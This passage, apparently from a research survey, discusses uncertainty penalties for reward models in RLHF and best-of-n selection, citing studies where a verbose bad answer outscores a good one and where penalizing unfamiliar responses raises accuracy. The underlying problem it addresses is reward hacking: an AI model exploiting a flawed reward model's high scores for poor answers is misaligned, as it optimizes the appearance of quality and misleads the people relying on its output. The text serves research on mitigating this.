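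An agent can avoid traps without completing the task. In the smaller grid, the average true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get if it wandered for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and never reached the goal. Singha also found that a very large $\lambda$ made the agent explore less and lowered its final return.

Unlike subtracting a penalty, division creates a further problem for reward models because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a divisor of 2, while another has a mean of 1.5 and a divisor of 1. The second wins by 1.5 to 1. If we subtract 3 from both means, the comparisons they predict stay the same, but the first response now wins by −0.5 to −1.5.

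Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, avoid the problem by discounting each score's distance from the average score of several responses to the same prompt. They multiply it by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's prediction interval. This resembles the shrinkage in a posterior mean more than it resembles risk aversion. But unreliable scores still affect the group average. In the paper's example, a wordy bad answer scores 20, which raises the average to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 counts as below average. The discount removes most of the bad answer's advantage but leaves the good answer's negative. Pan and colleagues tested how well their uncertainty estimates identify accurate reward predictions, where they did better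 than a deep ensemble, but did not report results from training a policy.

A penalty can also come from outside the ensemble. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract its prediction error from the score. Reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of error as a bonus to make agents explore unfamiliar states, which helps when the agent will find out the true reward. Best-of-n with a fixed reward model provides no such feedback, so Yu and colleagues penalize unfamiliar responses instead.

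With 512 candidate answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, choosing by reward alone gave 1.7%, reward and penalty together gave 11.0%, and the penalty alone gave 22.1%. The reward model was evidently so misleading on those tasks that ignoring its score worked best. The penalty does not estimate posterior variance. Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately gave slightly worse final results, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.
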